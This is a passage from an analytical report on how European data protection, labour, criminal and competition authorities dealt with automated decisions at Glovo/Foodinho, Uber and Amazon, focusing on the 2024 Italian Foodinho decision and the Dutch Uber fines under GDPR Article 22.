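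The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision from this inquiry, describes how Foodinho disabled the account. On the evening of 2 October, Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency report of the accident. At 9:01 the next morning, an operations manager told an employee to set the account to "disabled", as they had done "for the others". The system required a reason, but death was not on its list, so the reason recorded was "other". Foodinho said it had wanted to stop anyone else from using the account.

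Glovo blamed the email on human error. The authority disagreed, because the system sent the same email every time an account changed status, whatever the reason. The employee who closed the account said during the inspection that they did not know how the email came about.

A person had therefore made this decision for a defensible reason, and the problem with the result was obvious without Article 22. The message mattered to the inquiry because every other courier received it too. When Foodinho suspected misuse, it followed a procedure it called "grievance". It suspended the account and emailed the courier, who had six days to reply. If the courier did not reply, Foodinho sent a termination letter. If the courier did, the operations team read the answer and either restored or closed the account. But the system also sent the standard message, which presented the closure as final and did not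 mention any way to challenge it, so a courier who believed it had no reason to reply. Foodinho drafted better versions in February 2024, but only in English, and had not put them into use by November.

Foodinho also disputed the Italian authority's right to decide the case. It argued that its Spanish parent owned the platform, so the case belonged to the Spanish authority under the one-stop shop. The Italian authority replied that Foodinho's own contracts and privacy notices named Foodinho as the company that decided how to use couriers' data, and GlovoApp23 as a supplier acting on its behalf. According to another official summary of the 2023 order, the Corte di Cassazione's *Personalita' (diritti della)* (2023), who really decides is a question of fact. Foodinho's argument could still succeed for a platform whose foreign parent does take the decisions. Here it failed, and the Italian authority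 alone inspected, decided and fined, about 25 months after Galassi's death.

### Decisions that no human took

By the time of the new inspections the excellence score had four inputs, which covered the last 28 days on which a courier had used the platform. The weights differed from city to city. For Galassi's account in Florence, they were:

- orders delivered, 45%
- customers' ratings, 33%
- work in high-demand slots, which came to six hours a week, usually at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday, 17%
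- "no-shows", meaning slots that the courier booked but never checked in for, 5%

Each input ran from 0 to 5, and recent days counted for more than earlier ones. If the score is a plain weighted average, a Florence courier with perfect ratings and attendance, but the lowest values for deliveries and weekend dinners, would get 1.9 out of 5. The software also rescaled the results across all the couriers in a city. If the lowest value was 4 and the highest 5, the courier with 4 got 0. A courier's score could therefore fall only because others had delivered more.

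Booking opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 16:00, and couriers with the best scores could book first. Foodinho's own data showed slots that were full every day in Rome and Milan, which means that couriers with low scores were too late to book some of the work, although Foodinho maintained that couriers were free to choose their slots. Foodinho had also justified the no-show penalty by saying that an unused booking harms other couriers who could have taken the slot, which is true only if slots run short.

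Within a slot, a second algorithm assigned orders based on the courier's vehicle and position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the battery level of the courier's phone.

The authority held that both the score and the allocation of orders were solely automated decisions with significant effects. A Turin court had reached the same conclusion about the score in March 2024. In Amsterdam in 2021, drivers lost a similar point because they had not adequately explained how trip allocation affected them. Unlike the Italian inspectors, those drivers could not get the booking tables.

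Foodinho answered that people did intervene in the score, citing an expert report that had found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The authority thought this far too few for a company with thousands of couriers. A more serious problem was that the experts had counted corrections to existing scores and changes to the slots, such as extra places at a given hour. However many of these changes staff made, they would not be deciding what score a courier gets. A Palermo court had taken much the same view of Foodinho's systems in 2023. It said that Foodinho had alleged human involvement but not proved it, and that any involvement would come when staff entered data or started the system, leaving the final stage to the software.

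Couriers who disagreed with a customer's rating could lodge what Foodinho called a general complaint. They could not see which customer or order the rating came from, so they could hardly explain why it was wrong. Foodinho gave the authority no information about how it handled these complaints or how they ended. The complaints also concerned only one of the four inputs.

As a fallback, Foodinho argued that the score was necessary for its contract with couriers and so fell under an exception to Article 22. Somewhat surprisingly, the authority accepted that the contract exception applied, but it found that Foodinho could not rely on it without properly providing the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires. This reading is lenient to the platform. Foodinho may let software score its couriers as long as a person reviews the result when a courier objects, so whether couriers gain anything depends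 on the quality of that review.

The authority treated blocks in the same way. Glovo uses "block" to mean a suspension that lasts until the courier takes some action to resolve it. The software imposed one automatically when, for instance, a courier carried too much cash, had an expired document, reached an earnings limit or had not done compulsory training. Staff became involved only afterwards, to check the courier's papers and lift the block. In 2022 there were 53,861 blocks, about three for every two of the 36,545 couriers who made at least one delivery that year.

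A human reviewer is needed when the data are wrong, but seems to add little when a licence expires. Foodinho's facial recognition checks are an example of wrong data. The company used them between November 2020 and July 2022 to verify who was using an account. Bugs sometimes closed the process in the app, and the system recorded this as a failed attempt, which Foodinho said could lead to an unjustified block. It suspended the checks for this reason and brought them back in stages in 2023. The authority has since banned them because no Italian law authorised them.

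### What the expert report left out

Foodinho made its strongest claim of human review for deactivations, its term for normally permanent account closures. There were 6,369 in 2022, about one for every six active couriers. According to Foodinho, software searched the data for signs of misuse, and the operations team then checked the results by hand.

The same expert report was meant to prove this, partly by arguing that if the number of cases was low enough for people to handle, people had probably handled them. For the documents that new couriers submit when they sign up, the experts calculated the average number of checks per unit of time and found it compatible with human work. But an average can hide bursts of activity because it also includes quiet periods. In the detailed data, the authority found peaks well above the rate that the experts themselves considered humanly possible. These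 peaks concerned the admission of new couriers, so they are not evidence about how Foodinho closed accounts.

The experts counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022. The inspectors' figure for the full year is nearly 40% higher per day. The authority added that the same staff also had to deal with the 53,861 blocks, so they did not have the light workload on which the experts relied. But staff dealt with blocks only when lifting them, and the yearly total comes to about 17 deactivations a day, which a small team could review with care. The higher figure discredits the experts' inference, but it does not show that the workload was too heavy for real review.

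The decisive flaw was in the database query the experts used to select their cases. One of its conditions limited the results to records that contained an operator's email address in a particular format, which excluded any account the system had closed by itself with no operator attached. The experts were trying to establish whether people were behind the deactivations, but this method would have found human involvement in every case, even if the system had closed other accounts on its own.

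The filter may have excluded many cases. If both counts are right, there were 2,601 deactivations in the remaining 70 days of 2022, or 37 a day, against 13 a day in the period the experts studied. Either deactivations were nearly three times as frequent in January, February and the days around Christmas as in the rest of the year, or the query missed many of them. The authority did not say which, and it did not establish that the system had closed any particular account on its own. It could reject the report without establishing this, because Foodinho had to prove that human review had taken place.

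The inspectors discovered this because they had obtained the query and the files behind the report. The report alone would have given them a plausible number and an expert's signature. The obvious test is to count how many of all the deactivations in a period had no operator attached, and any authority could ask a platform to run it. Even that would show only whether somebody had pressed a button. The decision does not include how long staff spent on each case or how many couriers got their accounts back after replying. Foodinho gave the authority no evidence that its manual check had influenced any decision, much as Uber had been unable to show the Amsterdam court a conversation that changed an outcome.

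The authority concluded only that Foodinho had not shown a significant human contribution in at least some categories of deactivation, and it named four. The first was for couriers with several accounts in different cities, at least one of which Foodinho had already closed for fraud. The second was for couriers who used two accounts in different places at the same time. The third was for booking slots faster than a human could, such as two slots on different days within a second. The fourth was "other", for cases that fitted no definition.

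The authority reasoned that these cases left a reviewer nothing to verify. This is convincing for the one-second bookings, since an employee can read the same two timestamps as the software and will come to the same result. It does not suit the "other" category, because a case that fits no rule calls for the most judgement, so the finding there can rest only on Foodinho's failure to produce evidence. The authority had found that software made the decisions on the score, the allocation of orders and the blocks, but for these deactivations it found only that Foodinho had not proved its review. It did not say how many of the 6,369 belonged to the four categories. It relied on the data protection authorities' guideline against token gestures and on the SCHUFA judgment's broad notion of a decision.

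### What the human operators had been doing

The files Foodinho supplied to prove human involvement also contained the reasons operators had entered when disconnecting couriers. Two of these were "reassignments", meaning that the courier had refused or handed back orders, and "bad rating". Foodinho had told the inspectors that neither was used in Italy and that both were only options in the system, but operators had used both.

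Since 2019 Italian law has forbidden platforms to exclude delivery couriers, or give them less work, for turning down orders. So in these cases a human was involved in the decision but applied an unlawful reason. Article 22 of the GDPR does not address this, so the authority had to apply the Italian rule through the GDPR's general requirement that data processing be lawful. Foodinho removed both reasons from its systems in February 2024.

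The records also showed that staff at outside call centres had carried out numerous deactivations, although Foodinho had said that the centres only helped new couriers to sign up and assisted couriers during deliveries. Foodinho could not show that anyone had given the staff instructions for this work. The authority put the call centre staff at 256 people and treated the missing instructions as a breach of the rules on subcontractors. It could also have connected them with Article 22, but did not. Under the guideline, a reviewer needs the competence to change a decision, which is difficult to have without instructions.

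Foodinho did not fully know its own system either. In July 2023 the inspectors found that it held a second rating for every Italian courier, fixed at 4.5 and left over from an earlier version of the app. Foodinho learned of this rating from the inspection. Until August 2023 the app, even when closed, also sent couriers' locations to an outside company. Because Foodinho did not know everything its software recorded, it was poorly placed to supervise the software's decisions.

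### Orders, and a fine at half price

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for more than a dozen kinds of breach, including facial recognition, location tracking and unclear privacy notices. It did not specify in its decision how much of the fine was for the lack of human review.

The most relevant order gave Foodinho 60 days to guarantee couriers at least human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest automated decisions. Foodinho also had to train the staff who intervene and let them disregard the algorithm's output, so that they would not follow it out of habit. It had to start regular checks on the accuracy of the algorithms' results and stop penalising couriers for refusing delivery orders. The order requires a person to review a decision only when a courier asks, so Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024)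 overstates it by saying that Foodinho had to ensure that trained operators verify decisions made by algorithms. The order does not set a minimum time for a review or require Foodinho to report how often its staff overrule the software, so Foodinho could satisfy much of it with a trained team that never changes a decision.

Italian law lets a company settle such a fine by paying half within the time limit for an appeal. Foodinho said it would do this and would not contest the orders, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. It asked for more time because the changes were technically complex. The authority extended the deadline for most of the orders from 60 to 150 days, and the deadline for deleting the facial recognition data from 30 to 120.

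A company that the authority had already punished once, and that had then left most of its practices unchanged, could settle the repeat offence by paying half of the €5 million fine. That is €2.5 million, or about €68 for each active courier, and €100,000 less than the 2021 fine. This is a weak deterrent, but the discount can bring faster compliance. The 2021 decision spent years in the courts, and its orders had no force for much of that time, whereas a company that pays half and does not appeal has to start complying within months.

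It is unclear whether Foodinho complied. It had to send the authority a documented account of what it had changed, as it had done before. In January 2024 it promised to look into the data it was passing to outside companies, but its next submission, six weeks later, did not mention the subject. Similarly, it had drafted messages that nobody received. The 2024 decision establishes that a breach the authority had identified in 2021 was still going on more than three years later. Confirming that it has stopped would require another inspection of the systems.

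### How typical the Foodinho file is

On 22 July 2021, six weeks after the first Foodinho decision, the authority fined Foodinho's competitor Deliveroo €2.5 million, almost the same as Foodinho's fine (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021). Hodge (2021), writing in Compliance Week, read the two fines as a warning to employers that monitoring staff can be a major breach of the GDPR. Deliveroo had already dropped its booking system before the fine, as it had before the Bologna judgment.

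The authority was looking at the whole sector in those years, but it went back to Foodinho because a young man had died and his family had shown the press an email. Few wrongly closed accounts attract that kind of attention. Investigations on this scale are also uncommon. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*, an entry in a database of fines, ranks the €5 million fine fourth among 213 in employment matters and fourteenth among 543 in Italy. The inquiry took three visits, a specialist unit of the financial police and someone who could read a database query. The case does not show that authorities usually check claims of human review this closely, or that most platforms would fail if they did.

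The findings are also evidence about Glovo in other countries, although the decision binds only Foodinho, its Italian subsidiary. The authority noted that the platform works the same way wherever the group uses it, apart from local settings, and GlovoApp23 supplies it to all the group's companies as a standard tool. Automatic blocks and the standard message were part of that tool, so couriers outside Italy may well have encountered them too.

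## How a complaint from French drivers became an €825 million Dutch fine

The Italian authority could act alone against Glovo because Glovo's Italian subsidiary decided how to use couriers' data. Uber's French subsidiary, by contrast, only handles data for Uber B.V. in Amsterdam, the company with which drivers in France sign their contracts. The drivers' complaint therefore went through the one-stop shop to the Dutch authority, which fined Uber three times as a result. Only the third fine, issued more than six years after the complaint, concerned accounts that software had closed.

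### One complaint, several inquiries

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later, according to *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the first decision in the matter by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped the drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

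The Ligue sent the CNIL a supplement on 29 September 2020, which reached the Dutch authority on 11 January 2021. The authority told Uber in April that it was investigating, according to its second decision, *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to the CNIL's later summary of the complaint, the drivers objected to automated disconnections, the information Uber gave them and transfers of their data outside the EU. The Dutch authority decided these matters separately, with the disconnections last.

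That order probably reflects how hard each breach was to prove. An official can check a privacy notice by reading it, and can use contracts and server locations to find out where data go. But proving that nobody reviewed a suspension requires reconstructing what happened inside the company several years earlier.

The procedure is also slow. In the first case, the investigators finished their report on 30 June 2022. Uber answered in writing in September and in person the following January. The authority then had to submit its draft decision to the other authorities concerned before it fined Uber in December 2023. In the second case, the authorities concerned included all but seven in the European system, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*, so authorities from more than twenty countries could have objected to the draft.

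### Unreadable files and American servers

The first fine, of €10 million, was for making it hard for drivers to find out what data Uber held about them. To request their data in the app, drivers had to tap through a series of menus, including one called "Legal concerns". They received the data in comma-separated files, which a spreadsheet program may open as unbroken lines of text in France and the Netherlands, where the comma is also the decimal sign. Uber's notes explaining the values were only in English.

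Uber replied that the GDPR sets no maximum number of taps, and that French drivers have to sit an English test to get their licence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens answered that a candidate can make up for a bad English mark with good marks in other subjects. But it accepted that its investigators had wrongly ignored a privacy page that Uber added to the app in February 2022, and held that this page had ended that breach.

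The authority noted that people need access to their data to exercise their other rights, including in civil lawsuits. It still rated the seriousness of the breaches as "low" because Uber had given drivers some information, many drivers could open the files or read the notes, and the authority had seen no sign of substantial harm.

The authority showed its full calculation, which followed guidelines that the European authorities adopted in May 2023. The cap for each breach is 4% of the company's turnover in the year before the decision. Uber's turnover in 2022 was €29.75 billion, so the maximum was €1.19 billion. For breaches of low seriousness, the guidelines set the starting amount between zero and 10% of the maximum. The authority counted two breaches and chose €5 million for each, or 0.42% of the maximum. It refused to reduce the fine for Uber's cooperation, because the law requires companies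 to cooperate.

The authority imposed the second fine, of €290 million, on 22 July 2024. Uber had kept European drivers' data on servers in the United States. The data included locations and, for drivers in some countries, identity documents, criminal records and health data. The EU's highest court had struck down the main legal basis for such transfers in July 2020, and the authority found that Uber had not replaced it with adequate safeguards. By then the drivers' complaint had led to €300 million in fines, but no ruling on the software that had cut off their income.

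### The accounts that nobody reviewed

That ruling came in a decision dated 17 August 2026, which the authority confirmed four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for two breaches between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber breached Article 22 when its software temporarily closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed them when low ratings persisted. It also breached Article 13, which requires a company to inform people about such decisions when it collects their data.

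The authority's 2024 decision gives some idea of what counted as a low rating, since an average below 4.5 out of 5 could formerly lead to exclusion from the platform. A driver who had received only fours and fives, in equal numbers, would have fallen below that threshold with one more four.

The failure to inform drivers made the lack of human review harder to challenge, since few people ask for a human reviewer if they do not know that software made the decision. Nearly two in five Dutch residents were also unaware of their right to human intervention, according to April 2026 research by the Dutch authority, cited by the trade publication PPC Land.

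According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". This is the simplest kind of Article 22 breach. If no human took part, the authority did not need to decide how much a reviewer has to do. The Amsterdam courts had faced that harder question, because Uber said that two employees checked each fraud case before the company permanently closed an account. The authority's published finding on fraud covers only temporary suspensions, so it does not settle whether those checks were meaningful.

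This limits what other platforms can learn from the fine, although it is the largest ever for a breach of Article 22 (the only larger GDPR fine, Meta's €1.2 billion, concerned data transfers). The guideline against token gestures and the SCHUFA judgment both suggest that having an employee confirm each suspension with a click is not enough, but the Dutch authority has not yet applied them in a case with a fine this large. A platform that reads only the published findings could conclude that such clicks would keep it safe.

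It is also hard to check how the authority calculated the fine. In August neither it nor Uber had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. PPC Land reports that Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, which puts the maximum fine at roughly €1.78 billion and the actual fine at about 46% of that. The authority has not said how it divided the fine between the two breaches. Even if it split the fine equally, each half would be 23% of the maximum, more than twice the upper end of the range for low seriousness. So the authority either considered at least one of the breaches much more serious than unreadable files, or added a lot for aggravating circumstances.

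### Uber's defence

The authority found that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Both reports paraphrase Uber, so the difference may come from the reporters. The best evidence would be Uber's own records of these closures. The Italian inspectors obtained such records from Glovo, but nothing published so far indicates whether the Dutch authority obtained them from Uber.

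Uber publicly defended its temporary suspensions for suspected fraud differently, saying that they were usually brief and that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review. In saying this, it did not deny that software imposed the suspensions, so the dispute is about whether a short suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The authority thinks it does, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber. This seems right for a block of several days, but less obviously so for one that a driver clears within an hour. The published summaries do not give durations, which an appeal court would want. An Amsterdam court held in 2021 that an automatic deduction for a single ride was significant, which helps the authority.

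Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. It said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That is about one in a thousand of the roughly 120,000 Uber drivers active in Europe during the period the 2023 decision covered. If they were the only drivers affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver.

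But the figure covers one year out of several and leaves out temporary suspensions, for which neither side has published a number. These may have been far more common, as they were at Glovo in Italy, where temporary blocks outnumbered permanent closures by more than eight to one in 2022. The low figure also weakens Uber's position, because a single employee could have carefully reviewed 126 cases a year, or about one every three days.

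Uber's remaining objection was that the authority had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago", a statement that ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) carried in full. The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped. That is a good reason not to order Uber to change its practice, and perhaps to lower the fine, but it does not make the earlier suspensions lawful. Uber said that it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The published findings cover only the period up to 2022, so they do not assess the quality of those reviews.

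### Four years after the breach ended

Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October, according to the European Data Protection Board. PPC Land reported that Uber's challenges to the 2023 and 2024 fines were also still running in August. The three fines total almost €1.125 billion, and none is final. Under Dutch law an objection suspends a fine, so Uber has probably not had to pay any of it yet. The appeal over the 2026 fine could take several more years, according to *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026).

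A driver whom the software suspended in 2018 waited eight years for an authority to call that unlawful, and gets nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers. They would benefit if the authority's findings survived the appeal, but waiting for the outcome could add years to their case.

The delay increased Uber's fine in nominal terms, because the maximum depends on turnover in the year before the decision and Uber's turnover had grown by about half since 2022. The same percentage of its 2022 turnover would have been about €550 million instead of €825 million. A company that expects to grow therefore has some reason to settle a case early, although it may still prefer to put off paying for several years.

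The fine cannot have ended the breach, which had ended four years earlier, but the investigation may have. Uber knew from April 2021 that the authority was looking into the French complaints, and in 2022 it changed both its deactivation practice and the way drivers requested their data. But it was also fighting the Amsterdam lawsuits at the time, and neither side has said why the practice changed. If the investigation was the cause, the Dutch authority achieved more than its record of unfinished appeals suggests.

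The rules will probably have changed by the time the appeals end. Uber's argument about duration would not help a platform under the Platform Work Directive, because the directive's rule on suspensions makes no exception for brief ones. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would loosen Article 22. According to PPC Land, it would let a company rely on software alone in permitted cases, even if a human could have made the decision.

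### Amazon's warehouses in France and Germany

The one-stop shop eventually produced a single decision for Uber's drivers across Europe, whereas Amazon's warehouse workers in France and Germany got different decisions in each country. The Amazon cases were about monitoring and barely dealt with human review, but they show how differently two countries can apply the same regulation.

In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, €32 million. Workers there carry scanners that record each task as they do it. The CNIL objected mainly to three measures that Amazon derived from the scans. The first flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. The CNIL considered these measures excessive because workers might have to account for even a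 very short break.

Lower Saxony's data protection authority had gone further in 2020, when it ordered Amazon to stop continuously recording performance data at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. The administrative court in Hanover overturned the order in February 2023. It accepted that Amazon needed up-to-date figures on each worker to move staff to where the work was, and that the company could also use those figures for feedback and personnel decisions.

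The two outcomes do not directly contradict each other, since the CNIL objected to particular measures and the German authority objected to the continuous recording as a whole. Both were open to appeal, so they show how one authority and one lower court read the law, and higher courts might read it differently. The German authority lost after more than two years because a court gave more weight to the company's operational needs. Uber could make a similar argument about fraud, since a platform may lose money if it has to wait for a human before blocking a suspected fraudster.

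## What happens when several authorities pursue the same platform

The fines on Uber all came from data protection authorities. Glovo, owned by the German company Delivery Hero, has also faced labour inspectors, criminal prosecutors and two competition authorities. Some of them had far more leverage over the company than the Italian data protection authority, whose two fines totalled €5.1 million after the discount on the second. But their cases were about pay, employment status, safety and competition, and barely addressed who reviews the software's decisions.

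### Spain's dispute over employment status

In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Glovo's couriers were employees rather than freelancers. The court treated the software that tracked and rated them as evidence of control. Whether a person checked the ratings did not matter, because a courier rated by a human manager would also have been an employee.

The Rider Law of 2021 presumes that delivery couriers are employees if a platform directs their work, including through an algorithm. It also requires companies in every sector to tell the works council about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Representatives can use this to ask how a system selects people for dismissal, but the law does not require anyone to review the selection. Self-employed people have no works council, so Glovo's couriers could make little use of this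 duty until they established that they were employees.

The labour inspectorate acted on that argument by announcing sanctions of €79 million in 2022 over couriers in Barcelona and Valencia, and about €57 million in January 2023 over couriers in Madrid. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in social contributions and fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

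Glovo nevertheless kept using self-employed couriers until December 2024, when Delivery Hero announced that Glovo would move to employment contracts in Spain. A day later Óscar Pierre, Glovo's co-founder and head, had to answer a Barcelona judge's questions about possible crimes against workers' rights. The risk of a personal conviction may have prompted the change that the Supreme Court's ruling had not, although Glovo's bills were also mounting.

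The criminal case has continued despite the new contracts. Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026) reports that Pierre's lawyers asked the judge to close it in July 2026 and accused the inspectorate of "possible secondary motivations". Público's *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo* (2026) reports that the judge kept the case open in September because, in the judge's view, Glovo had maintained the same relationship with its couriers despite court rulings. Qué!'s *Glovo y los falsos autónomos* (2026) also reports the decision. The case then entered the stage that precedes a trial.

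In a smaller case, the Catalan labour inspectorate has opened proceedings against Glovo for not stopping deliveries during a red heat alert, with a possible fine of up to €49,180, according to Qué!'s *Las claves del expediente a Glovo* (2026). This case comes closer to human oversight, because somebody has to be able to halt an app in such weather. But the inspectorate is applying safety law, which does not require it to check who reviews decisions about individual couriers.

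None of these actions required a human reviewer, but employment status gives couriers a partial substitute for one. A Spanish employer must give written reasons for a dismissal, and the employee can ask a labour court to examine them. As in Australia, the court can reject a decision even if a human manager made it. The remedy is limited, because after an ordinary unfair dismissal the employer can usually pay 33 days' wages per year of service instead of taking the worker back. A courier who had worked for six months would get about 16 days' pay.

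Spain may extend the Rider Law to more workers. In August 2026 its labour ministry opened a consultation on applying the law to all digital platforms, including those for domestic services, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026).

### An administrator inside Foodinho

In Italy the most intrusive measure came from criminal law, which punishes *caporalato*, the exploitation of workers in need. The offence is traditionally associated with gangmasters in farming. Marchetti explains that under a 2016 law, a judge can place the company where the offence took place under judicial control instead of seizing it. The court then appoints an administrator who works alongside management without replacing it, according to L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento* (2026).

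Milan prosecutors imposed this control on Foodinho by urgent decree in early February 2026, and judge Roberto Crepaldi confirmed it on 19 February. They alleged that couriers worked 54 to 60 hours a week for pay up to 76.95% below the poverty threshold. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* reports that a Carabinieri labour unit had interviewed 41 couriers, then checked their statements against forensic analysis of the devices they used for the app.

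The administrator, an accountant, was to regularise workers, check for breaches of working conditions that would indicate exploitation, and take suitable measures even if they differed from what the company proposed. Some newspapers reported that the court had ordered Foodinho to hire 40,000 couriers. Glovo denied this in a statement carried by LaPresse, and later events proved it right.

Crepaldi also required Foodinho to introduce an algorithm "capable of guaranteeing" riders an income compatible with the Italian constitution, and to recalculate what it had already paid. The judge wanted a better formula rather than a person to check it. This makes sense for pay, because a bad formula underpays everyone and would stay in place if a reviewer only corrected single deliveries on request. Account closures are different, because whether a courier committed fraud depends on the facts of the individual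 case.

The administrator's mandate is poorly suited to enforcing human review. Italian criminal law lists the signs of exploitation as very low pay, excessive hours, safety breaches, and degrading working conditions, surveillance or housing. An administrator could use that list to examine how the app monitors couriers, but it gives no obvious reason to check whether anyone reads couriers' replies before closing their accounts.

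Later in February the Milan court took a similar measure against Deliveroo's Italian company, which had about 23,000 riders. More than 50 of them had testified, and the case was again mainly about pay. Eurofound (2026) gives a different legal basis, Article 34 of the anti-mafia code, which provides a preventive measure that courts typically use for businesses suspected of being under criminal influence.

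### A pay rise and the hours it left out

Companies under such measures usually negotiate an end to them by proposing reforms to the prosecutors. In May Glovo announced a plan that it said the prosecutors supported. From June it would raise the hourly minimum from €10 to €14 gross and pay at least €3 per order. It also promised vehicle safety measures, checks on who was using each account, and a supervisory body by the end of the year, according to Monaci, in *Glovo, rider's situation improves*. The reported measures did not include a reviewer for deactivations.

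By August the prosecutors opposed Foodinho's request to end the judicial control. The new rate of €14 an hour applied to time spent on deliveries, including the wait at the restaurant, but not to time between deliveries. Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) reports the prosecutors' calculation for about 26,000 couriers in June. Under Foodinho's method, about 855,000 hours counted as work, or 71.4% of the prosecutors' total. The difference was about 13 hours a month for each courier, worth €182 at the new rate, or nearly all of the €200 a month that the plan was supposed to add.

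Foodinho's method shows how a company can meet a numerical target by changing what it measures, although the method would make some sense for couriers who take a competitor's orders while they wait. The prosecutors discovered the change only because they had the data from the trial month. Paolo Storari, the prosecutor in charge, also called the pay algorithm "completely opaque", according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*.

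The prosecutor, Storari, wanted the administrator to make Foodinho hire all its couriers as employees. The judge, Crepaldi, refused on 21 September because that question belonged to the labour court, as Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l'istanza del pm* (2026) reports. The prosecutors' role was to secure minimum pay, not to decide the form of the contract, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro*. The prosecutors had appealed by 23 September. Deliveroo had by then reached an agreement with them at €14 an hour. The union USB objected that the prosecutors had just rejected this model at Glovo, according to a headline in Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026).

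### Two competition authorities

On 5 May 2026, officials of the Italian competition authority inspected the premises of Foodinho, another Glovo company and Deliveroo. They suspected the platforms of misleading consumers by presenting themselves, in codes of ethics and on websites, as more ethical than they were. The suspicion covered working conditions and legal compliance, "also with respect to the operating model and algorithm" (Italian Competition Authority, *Riders*, 2026).

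This investigation could address human review indirectly. If a platform told customers that people check its algorithm's decisions, and the inspectors found that nobody did, the authority could treat the claim as misleading without deciding what Article 22 means. However, a platform can avoid this kind of case by making no claims about human review. When the authority announced the investigation, it had suspicions but no findings.

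In the other competition case, which was unrelated to human review, the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in June 2025, partly for agreeing not to hire each other's staff. *Primo intervento della Commissione europea sui no-poaching agreements nei mercati del lavoro* (Di Giovanni, 2025) describes the case as the Commission's first action against such agreements in labour markets.

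### Did the stronger authorities leave oversight to the weakest?

Spain's claim against Glovo over employment status is almost ninety times as large as the two Italian data protection fines combined. In Milan, a judge put an administrator inside Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. Only the Italian data protection authority made the lack of human review a central part of its case, and it had no one inside Foodinho to check whether the company complied.

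A labour inspector who recovers social contributions has no power to fine a company for an empty review. Claims about pay and status are also easier to prove, since inspectors can compare hours with payments, and the result applies to thousands of people at once. An inspector with limited staff has good reason to start with those claims, so this focus does not show that the other authorities saw the problem with reviews and chose to ignore it.

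Data protection authorities also have strong legal powers. The Italian authority could have fined Foodinho up to €20 million in 2024 but chose €5 million. The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, more than Spain is claiming from Glovo. The main differences at Glovo were the amount the authority chose, the discount for early payment and the authority's lack of a continuing presence in the company.

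Labour courts have also dealt with automated decisions, in cases brought by workers or unions. In August 2023 a Turin labour court upheld a union's claim for information from a delivery platform that scored its couriers. The company had argued that the special procedure the union used was open only to employees, according to the decree (Tribunale di Torino, 2023). The court held that the platform was an employer and used its scores in a fully automated decision process, according to a summary in La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023). In 2026 a court ordered Glovo to reinstate a courier "dismissed by the algorithm", in the words of an Il Manifesto headline carried by Zazoom.

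Employment status still dominates Italian litigation. A union manual, NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), sorts the cases by theme, including safety, discrimination and the transparency of algorithms. Its six entries on employment status run from January 2020 to October 2025, and four of them are about Glovo. The hypothesis is therefore right about where most of the effort went, but the main reason is what each law lets an authority punish. The evidence also covers only one company in two countries, which is a narrow base for a general rule.

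### The case for several enforcers

If only one authority can act, a company has to satisfy or outlast only that one. A court annulled Foodinho's first data protection fine, and the annulment stood for seventeen months, but it did not stop labour courts, prosecutors or Spanish inspectors. Different authorities also receive different complaints, since a courier who would never write to a data protection authority may talk to a police officer about pay.

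The authorities also collect different evidence. The data protection inspectors copied database records at Foodinho's office, while the Carabinieri started with couriers and their phones. Each authority can miss evidence that the other finds. For example, a database may record that an operator closed an account, while the courier's phone may hold the unanswered messages.

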